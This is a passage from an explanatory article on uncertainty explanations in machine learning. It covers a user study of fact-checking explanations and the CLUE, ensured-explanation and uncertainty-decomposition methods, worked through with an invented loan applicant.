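The type of explanation had no significant effect on these decisions (p = 0.16). People with uncertainty explanations used verdicts least often, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. If a good decision means using a right verdict or declining a wrong one, the three groups made good decisions 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.7% of the time. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small benefit is still possible.

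The type of explanation also did not affect people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in every group, or how much they said they trusted the system. People reported using the explanation in about 60% of their decisions with either kind of text, and in 34% with the restatement. They also rated both texts as more helpful than the restatement, although neither text led to clearly better decisions.

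The documents may have made the explanations less necessary. Of the people without a written explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% of those with uncertainty explanations and 57% of those with verdict explanations. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of the documents. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations that quote evidence need not increase overreliance. That may be true only when the evidence is short and easy to open, and they warn that people may find it harder to spot misleading quotations from longer documents.

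### Doubts that do not match the certainty score

An explanation of uncertainty should contain more reasons for doubt when the model is less certain, but the eight texts in this experiment do not follow that pattern. Each contains three reasons, and the table counts how many are described as raising the model's certainty and how many as lowering it.

| Claim (shortened) | AI's verdict and certainty | AI right? | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
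|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most gun owners support background checks | True, 76% | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False, 67% | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| A scone can equal a third of daily calories | True, 35% | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| A windmill might never repay its energy | False, 31% | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True, 73% | No | 0 | 3 |
| Lagan Valley is among Northern Ireland's least wooded areas | False, 78% | No | 0 | 3 |
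| Only Ronaldo wore no rainbow armband at Euro 2020 | True, 29% | No | 0 | 3 |
| The economy is college students' top issue | False, 49% | No | 1 | 2 |

The reasons matched how well the documents supported the verdict and had little to do with how certain the model was. Of the 12 reasons given for right verdicts, 8 raised certainty, compared with 1 of 12 for wrong verdicts. The difference between high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts was small, at 4 of 12 and 5 of 12. Someone who declined every verdict whose three reasons were all for doubt would have decided well on seven of the eight claims. Eight selected claims with edited texts are too few to show that this rule works in general.

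The texts were less successful at explaining the model's uncertainty. The text about scones gives three reasons for certainty and none for doubt, so it doesn't explain why the score is only 35%. The text about gun owners misstates the claim's 82% as 18%, and lists a supposed link between the words "support" and "owners" as a reason for certainty. One participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

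*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* compares the method with a prompt without the phrase pairs, on three language models and two datasets, and reports that the method's explanations track uncertainty more faithfully. A method can improve on plain prompting and still leave mismatches like these.

### The smallest change that makes the model surer

Other methods attribute the model's uncertainty to the features of a case. An invented loan applicant, a beekeeper who earns most of the year's income in two months, can illustrate three of them. A bank trains four versions of its network, which estimate the beekeeper's chance of default at 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.15. The average is 0.55, so the system predicts default. The entropy of that average is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

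Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest realistic change to a record that would make the model surer. CLUE stands for "counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations", and is unrelated to the fact-checking method, which has the same abbreviation. It needs a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns from past records to compress each one into a short code and turn the code back into a plausible record. For credit data, the code has eight numbers. The method then works as follows:

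1. It compresses the applicant's record into a code.
2. It turns the code back into a record and calculates the entropy of the classifier's prediction for it.
3. It adds a penalty for the distance between this record and the original.
4. It adjusts the code to lower the total, and repeats the last two steps up to 35 times.
5. It highlights the features that changed. A numerical feature must have moved by at least 15 percentile points.

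The quantity to minimise is

entropy of the prediction + λ × distance from the original record

where λ controls how much a large change costs. The beekeeper's original record has a total of 0.99 + 0 = 0.99. Suppose that spreading the income evenly over the year lowers the average chance of default to 0.10, with an entropy of 0.47, and costs 0.20 in distance. The total is 0.67. Turning the beekeeper into a salaried employee with a longer credit history lowers the entropy to 0.29 but costs 0.60, for a total of 0.89. CLUE would choose the first change, so the display would highlight the seasonal income.

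The autoencoder is meant to keep the changes realistic. Without it, the search can find records that make the network certain but could not describe a real person. Antorán and colleagues point out that it doesn't help much to tell people they would have got a loan if their age had been −10.

They also checked whether the changes removed real uncertainty. They trained another generative model on each dataset and drew artificial cases from it. By treating this model as the true source of the data, they could calculate how uncertain each case really was. Their measure combined the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and 0 was the best possible score. On credit data, CLUE scored 0.29 for aleatoric uncertainty, against 0.63 for a rival method that replaces selected features. For epistemic uncertainty, which matters more for the beekeeper, the rival method did slightly better, with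 0.45 against CLUE's 0.52.

In a user study, graduate students in machine learning saw a case the model was uncertain about beside a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain case, compared with 62% when a person had picked it, 62% when it was random, and 53% with a simpler method. Each version had only ten participants, but the large advantage shows that CLUE helped people predict when the model would be unsure. The study did not test whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

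A highlighted feature may not be the only source of uncertainty, and it is not advice to the applicant. For one criminal defendant, CLUE could reduce the uncertainty by changing the prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge, or by changing the person's sex and age group. An officer who saw only one of these changes might never learn about the other. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore produces several different changes for each case, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a summary that developers can use to audit a model.

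### Changes that narrow the probability interval

Ensured explanations, from Löfström and colleagues, use the width of a Venn-Abers interval to measure epistemic uncertainty. The method changes one feature or a combination of features, recalculates the interval and compares its width with the original. An alternative with a narrower interval is an ensured explanation.

There are often many of these. With 500 calibration cases, a wine classifier had about 15 single-feature alternatives per case, of which 6 narrowed the interval. With combinations of features there were 39, of which 17 did. The researchers therefore rank the alternatives by

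(1 − w) × (1 − width) + w × probability of the predicted class

for weights w from 0 to 1. Negative weights favour alternatives that make the predicted class less likely. With w = 0, only the width counts. The researchers recommend w = 0.5.

Suppose the beekeeper's interval for default runs from 0.40 to 0.70, which merges to 0.54. Two changes would narrow it:

| Change | Interval | Width | Merged probability of default | Rank score, w = 0 | Rank score, w = 0.5 |
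|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Larger loan | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

With w = 0, the steady income comes first, and the officer learns what makes this case hard to judge. With the recommended weight, the larger loan comes first because it makes the predicted default more likely. The officer then learns what would make the system more confident in its prediction, which is less useful for deciding whether to trust that prediction.

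The recommended weight can even favour alternatives that widen the interval. In one of the researchers' examples, about house prices, the top-ranked alternatives greatly raised the probability of the prediction but slightly increased its uncertainty. A developer who wants to explain the model's uncertainty should first discard every alternative with a wider interval.

Venn-Abers prediction groups cases by score, so a change may also narrow the interval just by moving the beekeeper to a score that many salaried customers share. Löfström and colleagues illustrated the method on two datasets but did not test it with users.

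### Choosing or withholding the explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the two kinds of uncertainty to decide which explanation to show, if any. One of their ways of separating the two works for any set of models:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions

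epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The beekeeper's total is 0.99. The four predictions have entropies of 0.29, 0.47, 0.72 and 0.61, which average 0.52, so the epistemic part is 0.47. The system then follows these rules:

- **High epistemic uncertainty:** it withholds the explanation and tells the user that the model lacks training for this case.
- **Low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty:** it shows a counterfactual, which is the most similar training case from another class.
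- **Both low:** it shows SHAP attributions.

If 0.30 counts as high epistemic uncertainty, the officer gets no explanation of the beekeeper's prediction. If all four versions give 0.55 for a salaried applicant, the total uncertainty is the same as the beekeeper's, but all of it is aleatoric, so the officer would see the most similar past customer who repaid.

The last two rules are based on the idea that where classes overlap, a similar case from another class is easy to find but SHAP attributions are unstable. Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten tabular datasets. When they estimated uncertainty from a case's nearest neighbours, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals on all ten, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.89. This is unsurprising, since both quantities depend on whether training cases from another class are nearby. With the formulas above, the correlations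 ranged from −0.69 to 0.30, and the relationship was reversed on two datasets. With the same formulas, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with less stable SHAP attributions on all ten datasets, but the correlations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.56.

The argument for withholding explanations relies mainly on examples. For the glass sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty, SHAP gave barium content and refractive index as the main reasons for the predicted type of glass, but the sample was an outlier on both measurements. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules with users. The rules withhold the explanation but not the prediction, so the officer might still see "default, 0.55".

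Antorán and colleagues agree with Zhu and colleagues that an ordinary explanation of an uncertain prediction is unreliable, but they would explain the model's uncertainty about the beekeeper rather than only report it. CLUE gives the officer something to investigate. However, its autoencoder learned from the bank's past customers, so CLUE may highlight whatever makes the beekeeper unlike them, whether or not that difference affects repayment. Simply reporting that the model lacks training avoids this risk, but leaves the officer to work out what to check.

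### When the model is wrong and sure

All three methods depend on the model having some doubt. Suppose nearly all the bank's past customers with irregular incomes defaulted, so all four versions give the beekeeper a 0.95 chance of default, even though the beekeeper would repay.

- **CLUE:** The entropy is only 0.29. Antorán and colleagues apply CLUE to roughly the 20% most uncertain cases and recommend ordinary feature attributions for the rest, so the officer would see irregular income as the main reason for the prediction.
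- **Ensured explanations:** If 94 of 99 past applicants with similar scores defaulted, the interval runs from 0.94 to 0.95. Hardly any change could make it narrower.
- **Decomposition:** The four versions agree, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The aleatoric uncertainty is low too, and the officer gets a SHAP chart.

The officer sees a high score, a narrow interval and a plausible reason, with no sign that anything is missing. An officer who expects a warning about doubtful cases may even take the lack of one as reassurance.

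If a system explains its doubt only in the most uncertain cases, the number of errors it leaves unflagged depends on how often the model is wrong when it is sure. Suppose the system explains its doubt in the 200 most uncertain of 1,000 cases, and 65% of those predictions are right, which leaves 70 errors. If 95% of the other 800 predictions are right, 40 of the 110 total errors come without any explanation of doubt. If the model is overconfident and only 85% of the 800 are right, that rises to 120 of 190.

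As with NeutroSENSE, calibration can help if the system uses a fixed threshold, because lowering an overconfident score raises its entropy. If the system always picks the most uncertain 20%, temperature scaling of a single two-class network doesn't change which cases it picks, because they stay in the same order. If 95% of applicants with the beekeeper's score default, the score is already calibrated and will stay at 0.95.

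Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would catch some of these cases, but current estimates miss some unusual inputs. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, Antorán and colleagues found that their network's epistemic uncertainty grew in only one direction away from the training data. It would have stayed low for an applicant who was unusual in the other direction.

The fact-checking texts suggest a partial solution to the problem, because their reasons came from documents that the reader could also check. The model predicted with 73% certainty that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Its verdict explanation quoted a passage about the "vast majority of brands" and called exposure "nearly universal" for people who use standard tea bags. The uncertainty explanation quoted the words just before that passage, "Yes, but not all tea bags", which refute the claim. This quotation drew attention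 to a conflict that the certainty score did not reflect. Warren and colleagues do not report decisions for each claim, so it is unclear how many participants noticed the conflict.
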